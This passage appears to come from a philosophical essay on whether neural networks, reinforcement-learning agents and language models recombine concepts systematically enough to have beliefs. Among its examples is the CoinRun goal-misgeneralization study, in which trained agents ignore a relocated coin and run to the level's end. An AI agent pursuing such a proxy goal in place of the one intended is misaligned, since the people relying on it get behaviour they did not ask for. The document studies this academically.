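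A network may also succeed because its training covered more than the researchers intended. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, examined the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check progress during training. If we ignore which word names which operation, 179 of them had a combination of operations that already occurred in the training languages. A network could do well on these by recognising a familiar set of operations and working out which word named each one.

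This objection does not apply to the language used in the human comparison, because Lake and Baroni made sure that no training language could be turned into it just by renaming the words and colours. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this, but note that each of the language's operations was within the range of the training. A test of recombination should stay within that range.

Woydt and colleagues also ran the network ten times on each query and found three languages in which it was right only 41, 52 and 54 per cent of the time. In the language with the lowest score, the word for "twice" appeared in only one study example, where a colour followed by the words for "thrice" and then "twice" gave six circles. The word for "thrice" alone gave three, so the other word had to mean doubling, but the network often treated it as another word for "thrice".

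Anyone who made that mistake could catch it by checking, because applying "thrice" two times would give nine circles. But the network has to answer directly, without being able to test its guess against the examples. Woydt and colleagues regard this as a major weakness of the method and argue that a network needs to be able to check and correct the rules it has extracted. They cite recent language models trained to reason in steps as a breakthrough towards this. Some of the errors may therefore come from having to answer directly, and not only from what the network has learned.

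People make mistakes for such reasons too. About a fifth of the human answers were wrong even though the examples were in view, yet few would conclude that the participants couldn't combine two colour words. A strict critic who attributes these errors to lapses of attention has to accept a similar explanation for a network's errors if the evidence supports it.

A performance limit should show up when a task gets harder, for instance when a string is longer or its operations are more deeply nested. But yellow is no harder than green, and repeating a colour once is easier than repeating it three times. These failures therefore look more like gaps in what the network can do than like lapses, though a short, unchecked answer to a complicated string may well involve both. A comparison with people would help, but as Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge, nobody has given people the new strings. They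 strongly suspect that people would not fail in the same ways.

Irie and Lake discuss the method's limits in a later review, *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024), which does not reply directly to these experiments. They argue that researchers have underestimated networks because ordinary training neither rewards skills such as recombination nor lets networks practise them. They concede that practice helps only with problems similar to those practised, and suggest that larger networks may need to practise on more varied problems.

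This concession applies to the failure to repeat a colour nine times, which was outside the trained range, but not to the difference between yellow and green, because the network had practised with both.

### Language models and the problem of coverage

According to Irie and Lake, ordinary text may give language models some of the same practice. An article might explain an unfamiliar word and then use it in several new combinations, so a model that predicts the article well must infer the word's meaning and apply it immediately. They add that models may need further help with rare combinations. Models are also trained on trillions of words, while children learn a language from millions. Goodale and Mascarenhas report that GPT-4 reached 58 per cent on the coloured-circles task in 2023, but that figure is now only of historical interest.

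A fair test is difficult because it is hard to tell whether a combination was missing from the trillions of words in the training text. In the extreme case, a model might resemble the machine that Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a vast table of possible exchanges. Millière and Buckner reply that language models write sentences that were not in their training text, and that their capacity for memorisation is limited. This rules out a literal lookup table. A sceptic can still say that models only fill in gaps between similar examples, and so succeed with new sentences only when these are close to old ones.

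Researchers can avoid the problem by training smaller models on text they control. Millière and Buckner divide tests of these models into two groups. Tests of lexical generalisation put a known word into a known sentence pattern in which the model has not seen that word. Tests of structural generalisation require a new pattern, such as a longer chain of phrases like "the cup on the table in the kitchen". In artificial test languages, standard networks are nearly perfect at lexical generalisation but fail almost completely at structural generalisation.

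Evans's constraint concerns the first of these abilities. Filling in the cat's row of the household table only requires putting a new individual into familiar patterns, so a model could complete the table and still fail on longer sentences.

Standard networks are good at this, yet one of them got 99 per cent of the "jump" commands wrong. The difference may arise because how well a network recombines words depends partly on how many similar words it has learned. SCAN has only a few verbs like "jump", whereas one of the later tests has over 400 common nouns, so its training data contain many different words in the same position.

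The failures at structural generalisation may also be misleading. Millière and Buckner describe work that traces them partly to accidental features of the notation models had to answer in. For example, a structure might always occur at the same position in the training data, so a model could learn the position instead of the structure. When researchers removed such accidents from the training data without changing the meanings, standard networks did significantly better.

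In a 2025 study that Millière and Buckner also cite, Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which every verb came directly after its subject. The models still chose the right verb form when many other words came between the subject and the verb. They could not have learned this by memorizing such sentences, because their training text contained none.

### Features that recur across contexts

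A network that succeeds on familiar combinations may have memorised them, and changes during training sometimes show whether it has. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a process called grokking. A network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. If training continues, it may suddenly start to do well on new examples too, even though its answers to the training examples may be no better than before. Measures of its internal complexity often fall at the same time. We would expect both changes if the network had replaced a long list of entries with a few shared parts, as in the argument from efficiency.

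Researchers look for shared parts in large language models by searching for "features", patterns of activity that correspond to particular things or properties. They often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's activity down into these patterns. Beckmann and Queloz report that Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, an early Anthropic model. It was active when the model read different descriptions of the bridge, in different languages, and when it received a picture of the bridge. It was most active only when the input concerned that bridge, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general.

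When the researchers also turned the feature up, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge. When someone asked it for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, it answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself". The feature therefore affects what the model writes as well as reflecting what it has read.

This is better evidence of a constituent than the edits that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, because those concerned a single fact. The same feature responds to many different sentences about the bridge, as we would expect of an ability to think of the bridge. The answer about McDonald's also has the form of a recombination, though an absurd one, with the bridge where a food should be.

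But making a model talk about the bridge is easier than making it have a particular new thought about it. A stricter test would be like swapping the dog's pattern for the cat's. Researchers would swap in a feature for the Brooklyn Bridge while the model was working out when the Golden Gate Bridge opened, and see whether it gave the Brooklyn Bridge's date instead.

Beckmann and Queloz also note that sparse autoencoders may pick out statistical artefacts or split a single feature into several. The second problem matters more here. If the model used one pattern for the bridge in travel guides and another in engineering reports, it would be more like the bee that has one representation of the hive outdoors and another indoors.

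Researchers have gone further with small networks. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 study of variable binding, or keeping track of which value belongs to which name, as when a program sets x to 4 and then sets y to x. The network developed specialised circuits that used its patterns of activity as a kind of addressable memory. Also in 2025, Tang and colleagues worked out how a network generalised compositionally on an artificial task. Some components passed along information about position, while others retrieved the items that an operation had to act on.

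Unlike the animal experiments, Tang and colleagues' work examined new combinations and internal activity together, so they could identify which parts of the network produced its success at recombination. But their task was small and artificial, and the studies that identified features in large language models did not hold particular combinations out of training.

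## What policies trained by reward can recombine

A network that acts is a better candidate for belief than one that only translates strings. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward when they go well, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. The result is a policy, a function that maps the agent's observations to actions and is now usually a neural network.

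Reward provides the measure of success that success semantics requires. But Whyte's formulas also require beliefs and desires that can combine in different ways, and a policy may have no separate states of either kind. A single network maps images to movements, and whatever it has learned about the world may be inseparable from what it is disposed to do. This worry is additional to entanglement, which concerns the parts of a single representation.

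### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. A program generated the levels, so the agents couldn't succeed by memorising a route. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to the end wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

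At least four descriptions of such an agent fit what it did in training:

| Description of the agent | Coin at the end | Coin in the middle | End wall it can run through |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants the coin and keeps track of where the coin is | runs to the end | stops at the coin | goes wherever the coin is |
| It wants the coin and believes that the coin is always by the end wall | runs to the end | runs past the coin | stops at the wall |
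| It wants to reach the end wall | runs to the end | runs past the coin | stops at the wall |
| It has a tendency to move right | runs to the end | runs past the coin | runs through the wall |

All four descriptions predict the same behaviour in training, so a perfect training record doesn't show which one is right. The agent's behaviour when the coin is moved is evidence against the description that it wants the coin and keeps track of it.

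Whyte's account of basic desires seems to support the interpretation that the agent wants the coin but has a false belief about where it is, because the coin brought the reward that reinforced its behaviour. But the agent doesn't revise this supposed belief when it sees the coin in the middle of the level, and a state that doesn't change in response to such obvious evidence looks more like a habit than a belief.

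In another test, the agent could run through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it reached the wall, so "move right" fits its behaviour best. That phrase describes a way of acting and doesn't divide into a desire and a belief.

The training method also produces a "critic", which estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses moves. Across 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates. The estimates were highest when the agent was touching the end wall, yet the agent ran on through it. If the critic's estimate were a desire for the wall, it should have combined with the agent's beliefs to keep the agent there.

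Chance successes make such an agent look better than it is. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study that shares the game's name, an agent with the usual training got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the trained agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by moving the coin in just 2 per cent of the training levels. Those levels are examples of what the test measures, so this isn't quite a test of recombination. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) provides better evidence, because agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere, including places where they had never come across one. In a maze, however, Langosco and colleagues found that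 agents kept heading for a corner until the region where the reward might appear was quite large.

Another of their agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. It had therefore not stored "yellow line" as an indivisible whole, but nothing in its training had required it to represent the shape.

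A third game rewarded agents only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always worth having. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests. An agent that represented keys as a means of opening chests should have stopped collecting them once it had enough, much as Hurley's rats press a lever less when pressing stops producing food. The comparison is a little unfair, because the rats could learn during their test, whereas the agents had finished training. Still, Camp's argument about instrumental reasoning applies only to animals that represent one thing as a way to bring about another, and these agents show little sign of doing so.

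### Following new instructions

The CoinRun agent had only one task, so the researchers could move the coin but couldn't give the agent a different goal. In *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (2019), Hill, Lampinen and colleagues used reward to train agents to follow instructions. Each agent sees a simulated room in first person, receives an instruction such as "lift a helicopter", and chooses one of 26 small movements at each step. Finding an object takes about 20 steps.

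In one experiment, the agent learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. The researchers then told it to lift 12 objects that it had found but never lifted. Its accuracy was nearly perfect, even though eight of the 12 were vehicles and it had never practised lifting a vehicle. In another experiment, the agent learned to lift every object but to put only some of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the others on the one it was told to use with over 90 per cent accuracy, although each room contained three small objects to choose from.

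The agent followed instructions that combined verbs and objects in ways its training had not. It used its ability to recognise a pencil to find the pencil, lift it and put it on a bed. If that ability had worked only for lifting, the agent could not have used it to follow the instruction to put the pencil on the bed. This is more flexible than the state of Evans's rat and resembles the bee's use of one piece of information on two flights.

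The instructions, which arrive already divided into a verb and a noun, may not be the only reason the agents could recombine what they had learned. Hill and colleagues tested this with a task in which the agent had to collect objects of one colour and shape. Some agents received an instruction naming the right kind, while others had to find out by picking something up. Excluding the cases in which their first guess was wrong, the agents without instructions did well above chance on new combinations of colour and shape. Their performance also dropped about as much between training and test as that of the agents with instructions. The researchers don't regard this evidence as conclusive.

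Other experiments varied the agent's experience. The percentages show accuracy on held-out combinations:

| Task | Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Find something that is *not* the named object | 6 objects in training | 40 |
| | 40 objects in training | 60 |
| | 100 objects in training | 78 |
| Put an object on the bed | flat grid, seen from above | 40 |
| | flat grid, view centred on the agent | 60 |
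| | three-dimensional room | 63 |
| Choose the object with a given colour and shape | one still picture | 80 |
| | agent that can move and look around | 100 |

The agents in the first task chose between two objects, so chance was 50%, and those trained on six objects did worse than that. When told to find something that was not a teddy, they tended to go to the teddy.

The difference between the two flat grids is harder to explain. Hill and colleagues think the view centred on the agent helps because the agent always appears in the same place. The same movement then looks much the same wherever the agent makes it, which may help the network to divide its experience into reusable pieces. The centred view also hides distant parts of the room, but a version that kept the whole room in view did just as well, at 64 per cent.

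The agent's basic design was the same throughout, so whether it recombined depended heavily on its experience. Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly reply that this is their point, because the network itself did not guarantee that an agent able to find and lift a pencil could also put it on the bed. Hill and colleagues deny that their agent is completely systematic, and they warn that control in their simulated room is far simpler than in the real world.

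### Robots that can grasp but can't find

Recent robot policies are much larger, but some of them do worse on a similar test. These policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) tested one, SmolVLA, on a simulated arm that had to grasp one of five objects on a table. SmolVLA learned by imitating recordings of other agents that had learned by reward, so reward affected it only indirectly.

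The table had five small regions, which makes 25 pairings of an object with a region. Training used three regions for each object, or 15 pairings, and the test used the other ten. Every object and every region therefore appeared in training. The researchers ran 100 trials in each condition:

| Result | Trained pairings | Held-out pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Grasped the named object | 44% | 0% |
| Finished within 5 cm of the named object | 100% | 2% |
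| Grasped any object | 57% | 31% |

The policy could still grasp objects in the held-out pairings, but it no longer went to the right object. It had apparently learned to associate each object's name with three places. Similarly, the agent in CoinRun learned to go to a place instead of an object.

More varied training didn't solve the problem here. With objects scattered over the whole table in both training and testing, SmolVLA grasped the right one in only 2 per cent of trials, even after 100,000 demonstrations. A larger model did so in 6 per cent. The agents in Hill and colleagues' room also faced objects in random positions, but they learned by reward and had an easier control task, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

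Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, also observed that policies often fail to find the right target while keeping their local skills. They added a module that uses object positions to guide the robot's hand close to the named object, into a position like those in the policy's training. The original policy then takes over without further training. This raised success on new combinations by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75 points on a real robot.

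So the policy could apply its skill to a new combination once something else specified where to go. The robot as a whole can recombine, even though the policy alone often can't. There is no obvious reason to restrict belief to the policy, since a brain also has parts that do different jobs. *Generalizable robotic manipulation through compositional skill reuse* (2026) describes a system that takes this division further by separating high-level reasoning about the task from the skills that carry it out, so it can use existing skills in new tasks without retraining. But as with Smolensky's networks, designers built the parts into these systems, so the systems don't show that training produces such parts.

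Another remedy is to give the policy more examples. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) reviews several methods for handling new combinations of skills, including one that generates attempts at them and adds the successful attempts to the training data. This may be a good way to improve a robot, but the policy has then been trained on the combinations that were held out to test it.

### An agent that labels what it meets

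It is hard to see what a large policy has fused together. Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019), in *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, built an agent small enough to examine completely. Its world contains 27 objects that differ in mass, size and electric charge. Each property has three possible values, such as small, medium and big. The agent observes none of these properties and receives only a number from 1 to 27 that identifies the object.

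The agent can perform six experiments, two for each property. For example, both weighing an object and hitting it reveal its mass. In each round, the agent chooses an experiment, predicts one of three outcomes and receives a reward if the prediction is right.

The simplest version connects each object directly to the 18 possible predictions, which makes it a lookup table. The other version has a layer of nine "labels" in between and works as follows:

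1. The agent moves at random from the object to one of the labels, favouring stronger connections.
2. It moves from that label to a prediction in the same way.
3. If the prediction is right, both connections become stronger.

Nobody tells the agent what the labels are for, but after about five million rounds they largely correspond to values of the hidden properties, so that one label might stand for being heavy. The lookup table learns much faster, in about 10,000 rounds. It needs 486 connections and the version with labels needs 405, so the labels save very little in a world this small, as we would expect from the argument from efficiency.

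The labels help when a combination is missing from training. Suppose the agent has often hit object 14 but has never put it on the scale. If it has learned to label object 14 "heavy" when predicting the effects of hitting it, it can use the same label to predict a high reading on the scale, because it has learned from other objects that heavy things give high readings. On a held-out pair of this kind, the agents with labels were right 69 per cent of the time on average, though results varied widely. The lookup table never did better than chance, which is one in three.

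Ried and colleagues claim only that their agent partly satisfies Evans's constraint. An agent that has learned well gives every object one value of each property, so each label applies to several objects. This shows some compositionality, of the sort Carruthers considers sufficient, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent can combine every label with every object.

With 27 objects and nine labels, there are 243 possible combinations. An ideal agent has strong connections for the 81 true ones, three for each object. Each label then applies to nine objects, which is enough for Carruthers's weak constraint. Evans would also require the agent to be able to think that object 14 is light when it is heavy. The agent has a weak connection from object 14 to "light" and would make a false prediction if it followed that connection, but it cannot consider the idea without acting on it.

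The agent also has only one kind of goal, to make correct predictions. It is close to a working version of the household agent whose only goal was to keep an accurate log.

### What can be extracted from a competent agent

Most agents are not so easy to read. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem that applies whatever an agent is like inside, as long as it is good enough at pursuing many different goals. They make the following assumptions:

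- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities governing what happens don't change.
- The agent has at least two actions, observes the whole state and chooses the same action whenever the history and the goal are the same.
- The agent can accept goals that consist of up to n sub-goals in order, and goals that offer a choice between such sequences.
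- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, the agent does at least 90 per cent as well as an ideal agent.

Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem says that one can work out an estimate of P from the agent's choices alone, with an error no larger than this:

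> √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.22 for goals with 11 sub-goals, 0.07 for 101 and 0.02 for 1,001. For goals with 1,001 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.065 even if the agent does only a tenth as well as the ideal one.

The extraction works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose a household robot must open a sticky latch that opens on 70 per cent of tries. We give it the goal of either turning left and then having the latch open at most six times in ten tries, or turning right and then having it open more than six times in ten. The chance of more than six openings is 65 per cent, so an ideal robot turns right. If we change "six" to "seven" in both options, the chance of more than seven openings is only 38 per cent, so the robot turns left. From this switch we can infer, without looking inside the robot, that the latch opens with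 a probability of about 0.65 to 0.74. Goals with more tries narrow the range.

The researchers also tried a version of the method on trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything and to agents that choose partly at random, though in the random case δ must be below one half.

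The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal has to be met straight after the first action, nothing useful about these probabilities can be inferred from even a perfect agent's choices, because the same choices can be perfect whatever P is. If the robot must get the door open in one step, it may only need to know that trying the latch is its best option, not how often the latch works. The CoinRun agent plays long levels, but the theorem doesn't apply to it either, because it can't accept different goals.

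A competent agent with a "world model" does not necessarily have beliefs about how its world works. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the term has many meanings, and that one can regard even a policy as containing a model implicitly. Richens and colleagues say that they prove only that the policy encodes a model. They don't prove that the agent uses it to plan, or make claims about what the agent knows.

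The theorem doesn't show that the agent can recombine the model's parts. The theorem depends only on the agent's choices, so it applies equally to a lookup table that lists the right action for every history and goal. We could extract the probability that the latch opens from such a table and combine it with other probabilities to predict something new, but we would be doing the recombining, because the table would have no state for the latch that could be used elsewhere.

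The argument from efficiency implies that an agent that succeeds at all the possible goals probably has shared parts, because there are far too many goals to store an answer for each. But Richens and colleagues note that their proof requires success at only a small selection of the goals. An agent could store the answers for those in a much smaller table. So the fact that a model can be extracted from an agent is weaker evidence of shared parts than the agent's success at a wide range of goals that were missing from training.

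The extracted model also differs from a set of beliefs because it describes how the world really works, to within the margin of error, whereas beliefs can be false. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, even if it is wrong. But this version assumes that the agent has a model of its own, which a sceptic would want them to prove.

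### Unfamiliar games

In each of these cases, researchers tested the agent in the world where it had trained, or in one very like it. ARC-AGI-3 uses a set of turn-based games to test what an AI system does in an unfamiliar world. The games come without instructions, so a player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what the goal is. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's latest flagship model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9 per cent with another.

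The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The headline scores differ partly because the model did different amounts of reasoning, but at the reasoning setting where the standard harness scored 62.7 per cent, the other still scored 98.6 per cent. At a low setting, the scores were 17.5 and 98 per cent respectively.

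The model could evidently work out how most of the games operate when it didn't lose track of its reasoning, though someone who saw only its score of 17.5 per cent might well have concluded otherwise. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar case with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it could retain its reasoning. A low score, like a person's lapse of memory, therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a gap in what the model can think.

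The high score doesn't establish full recombination either. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't claim the model has general intelligence. Unlike the experiments by Hill and colleagues, the games also don't hold out particular combinations of familiar elements, so we can't tell from a score which combinations were new to the model.

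The model's notes are more informative. In one game it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms. The symbol 8 occurs twice, with a different operation each time. Other notes record where things are and which control performs which operation. This information doesn't depend on any particular plan, so the model could use it to extend a mechanism or to shorten it again. The CoinRun agent showed no such separation between what it took to be true and what it was disposed to do.

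How the model uses the notes determines whether they reveal constituents of its own states. An experimenter could swap the 8 and the 10 in a saved note about the controls and see whether the model then operates the wrong mechanisms. This would be a fairly direct test with the standard harness, because the model carries forward only the notes. With the other harness, the model might ignore the altered note and rely on reasoning that nobody outside OpenAI can read.

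## Whether approximate recombination is enough for belief

Animals and trained networks usually manage some new combinations and fail at others, so we need to know how many combinations a believer can fail at. Suppose the household acquires a rabbit and a parrot, which brings it to six individuals. With five properties, that makes 30 pairings. Researchers train an agent on 20 of them and keep the other ten for a test. Each test requires the agent to fetch a particular item, such as Anna's towel or the parrot's food, so it must get both the individual and the property right. The agent passes nine of the ten tests at the first attempt, but when the cat is wet, it fetches the wrong thing.

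| | asleep | hungry | outdoors | ill | wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | trained | passed | trained | trained | passed |
| Ben | passed | trained | passed | trained | trained |
| the dog | trained | trained | passed | passed | trained |
| the cat | passed | trained | trained | trained | **failed** |
| the rabbit | trained | trained | trained | passed | trained |
| the parrot | trained | passed | trained | trained | trained |

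Luck does not plausibly explain the nine successes. Even an agent that always recognised the individual but guessed among the five properties would get nine or more right only about four times in a million.

### What the wet cat means for each position

If the failure is a real gap, a critic who requires full recombination can't credit the agent with all 29 of the other thoughts, because one missing combination violates Evans's constraint. The critic could say that the agent has no concept of the cat, which leaves a complete grid of 25 thoughts about the others, or that it has no concept of being wet, which leaves a complete grid of 24. But the agent coped with two other new pairings, a sleeping cat and a wet Anna, so there is no good reason to deny it either concept. The critic therefore needs to know whether the agent is unable to think that the cat is wet or was merely prevented from doing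 so this time. Evans says that the constraint is an ideal, which may allow for an interruption, but it is less clear that it allows for a gap.

Someone who thinks that limited recombination is enough can accept the gap. The agent meets Carruthers's weak constraint even if it can never think that the cat is wet, so it lacks one belief and may have the rest. Carruthers would still want to know why it failed, because he requires thoughts to have their effects through their parts. If the agent stores a whole picture for each pairing and picks the nearest match, the nine successes also count for less. Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, describes concepts in Camp's sense as "spontaneously, systematically recombinable representations". Camp would probably care less about one gap than about whether the agent ever thinks of the cat unprompted.

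A success semanticist who requires no structure asks only whether the agent has a state that would make it act successfully, given its desires, if the cat were wet. An agent without such a state lacks the belief that the cat is wet, and a little training would supply it. But fetching the wrong thing doesn't prove that the state is missing, because the agent may know that the cat is wet and not want to dry it.

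### When a failure shows a missing ability

Following Noam Chomsky, cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance. Competence is usually defined as the knowledge behind an ability, and performance as what someone does with that knowledge on a given occasion. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the subject and still fail because of nerves. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence without assuming human knowledge, as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions.

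We can't tell from the agent's score which kind of failure this was. An agent that can manage every pairing but slips one time in ten would most often get nine out of ten. An agent with one permanent gap and no slips would get nine every time. If researchers repeat the test without telling the agent how it did, slips should fall on different pairings, while a gap should cause a failure on the wet cat every time. An agent that slips one time in ten has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on the wet cat in all of five tests. Since a network may always respond in the same way to the same input, the researchers should also vary irrelevant details, such as the lighting.

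Even a stable failure can have a cause outside the ability in question. In the mirror test, experimenters mark an animal's body and see whether it uses a mirror to find the mark. An animal that recognises itself may fail because it has no interest in removing the mark. Millière and Rathkopf describe three comparable problems in networks:

- **The test demands something extra.** Hu and Frank asked language models whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" was better English. The models often did better when the researchers skipped the question and compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences.
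- **The network has too little computation.** One model had to say what was too big when someone tried to put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars. It favoured "jars" after a few internal steps and "glow sticks" after more.
- **Another process interferes.** During grokking, a network may already have a general method of addition, but its memorised answers get in the way until training removes them.

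So in principle, animals and networks can have the same excuse as people. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the failure comes from the parts that normally produce success or from something else. If the cause is a lack of time or a competing response, removing that obstacle should restore the right behaviour without any training on the missing pairing. An excuse that never leads to such a prediction could be used to explain away any failure by any agent.

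It isn't always obvious whether researchers have removed an obstacle or supplied a missing ability. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network that Kobayashi and colleagues trained on tasks that combined hidden variables. They could read the variables from the network's activity, but the network didn't use them on new kinds of combination. It succeeded only when they added a second network that took the variables as input. That seems more like supplying an ability than removing an obstacle, since the original network had no working way to put its information together. The original network is a real example of the gap in Evans's argument, where an agent has the parts of a thought but can't use them together.

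The nine successes need checking as well. In one task meant to test whether animals understand sameness, an animal sees two matching shapes and has to choose another matching pair over a pair that differs. According to Vegner and colleagues, Young and others showed that some animals succeed just by responding to how varied a set of items is. The household agent might similarly have found an easier way to pass, which is a good reason to look at how it works.

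### Whether the design must explain the success

Suppose the wet cat was only a slip and the agent can manage all 30 pairings. Goodale and Mascarenhas would still ask why it can. They consider the reply that networks need only be as systematic as people are, since people also behave unsystematically at times. For example, someone who has had a bad experience with a man called Bill may respond oddly to a sentence about Bill. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge concerned the system that produces the behaviour, not the imitation of human behaviour, and that a mind could recombine perfectly while we had no idea why.

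The best reason to want an explanation is that any test is finite. If a tortoise joins the household, the agent's past successes don't by themselves show whether it can think that the tortoise is hungry. If we know that the agent uses a single component to represent hunger in all six individuals, we have some reason to expect that it can. Anyone who follows Evans also needs to know whether the agent uses the same ability each time, which correct behaviour alone doesn't show.

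The best argument for a purely behavioural standard is that people already use it with each other. We attribute beliefs to our friends without knowing how their brains recombine thoughts, and we wouldn't withdraw those attributions if neuroscientists found that brains don't guarantee recombination. Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, notes that classical symbolic architectures probably can't make systematicity a matter of law either. He also quotes Fodor's admission that a mind could conceivably grasp that Mary loves John but not that John loves Mary. Fodor was therefore demanding that theories of mind explain systematicity, not that every believer have it.

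Much of this dispute disappears if we ask separately why this agent recombines its thoughts and why every agent with its architecture would. Researchers might find that the agent has a single component for hunger, which it uses no matter whose hunger it is thinking about. That would explain its success at recombination even if most networks of the same design never developed such a component. Explaining why all of them would develop one matters to a theory of cognition, but whether this agent believes that the dog is hungry shouldn't depend on how other agents turned out.

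A success semanticist can decline even the more modest request and say that the agent has its beliefs no matter what explains them. According to Vegner and colleagues, a model that behaved systematically without systematic representations would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Such a model would also give the success semanticist a real agent to cite instead of the imaginary lookup-table mind.

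### One standard for people, animals and machines

Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of comparing other creatures with an inflated picture of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect scores from networks while ignoring human errors. If a network's errors also come from limits unrelated to the ability being tested, it may be reasonable to discount them as well. But if human ability is closer to human performance than linguists have assumed, people's errors should count against them too.

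Test conditions can change how language models compare with people on grammar. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences. Millière and Rathkopf report that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against both seeing human traits in a model too readily and dismissing an ability because it doesn't take a human form.

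Millière and Buckner think that the dispute over Lake and Baroni's network depends on which standard researchers have in mind, the guaranteed competence of an ideal symbol system or the sometimes unsystematic performance of people. For belief, it seems fairly clear that the human standard is the right one, because people have beliefs, so a standard they fail can't be a condition for having them. If human competence also has gaps, belief must allow for those too.

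The same standard can still require different evidence for people and networks. If a person who talks about wet dogs and sleeping cats hesitates over a wet cat, we assume they can think of one, because we know a great deal about people. We know much less about which abilities usually occur together in a network. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?*, a talk from January 2026, proposes evaluating AI systems with methods developed for animals, infants and patients with brain injuries. It suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. Lake and Baroni's network may be an example, since Goodale and Mascarenhas found that its accuracy on one kind of string was much higher when a word meant green than when it meant yellow.

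If the talk is right, a test that works well for children may mislead us about machines, because passing one part of it may not predict success in the rest. We therefore have reason to test machines more thoroughly, but an unusual pattern of results doesn't prove that concepts are missing. Millière and Rathkopf point out that a network could add numbers by a method no human uses and still be competent at addition, as long as the method was general. A giant table of memorised sums would not be enough. It is fair to presume that a person's failure has an excuse and to ask for evidence that a network's does, provided that we accept the evidence when somebody finds it.

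### Whether belief needs a coherent body of thought

An agent could form all 30 thoughts and still believe both that the dog is asleep in its basket and that it is outdoors chasing the cat. Queloz distinguishes two senses of systematicity. Microsystematicity is the structure inside a thought, the recombinable parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. Macrosystematicity is the way many thoughts fit together. A body of thought is more macrosystematic if it is consistent, its parts support each other, it has no serious omissions, and it brings particular cases under relatively few general principles.

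He regards internal structure as mainly all or nothing and integration as a matter of degree. He is describing the structure of what someone thinks, not how much a particular thinker can do, so his view is consistent with an agent that manages nine new pairings out of ten. The thought that the cat is wet has the same parts whether or not the agent can form it.

Neither kind of systematicity guarantees the other. A mind that worked as a lookup table could have 30 entries that never contradict each other, and an agent whose concepts recombine well could still contradict itself constantly. Macrosystematicity is closer to Davidson's network of beliefs than to Evans's grid.

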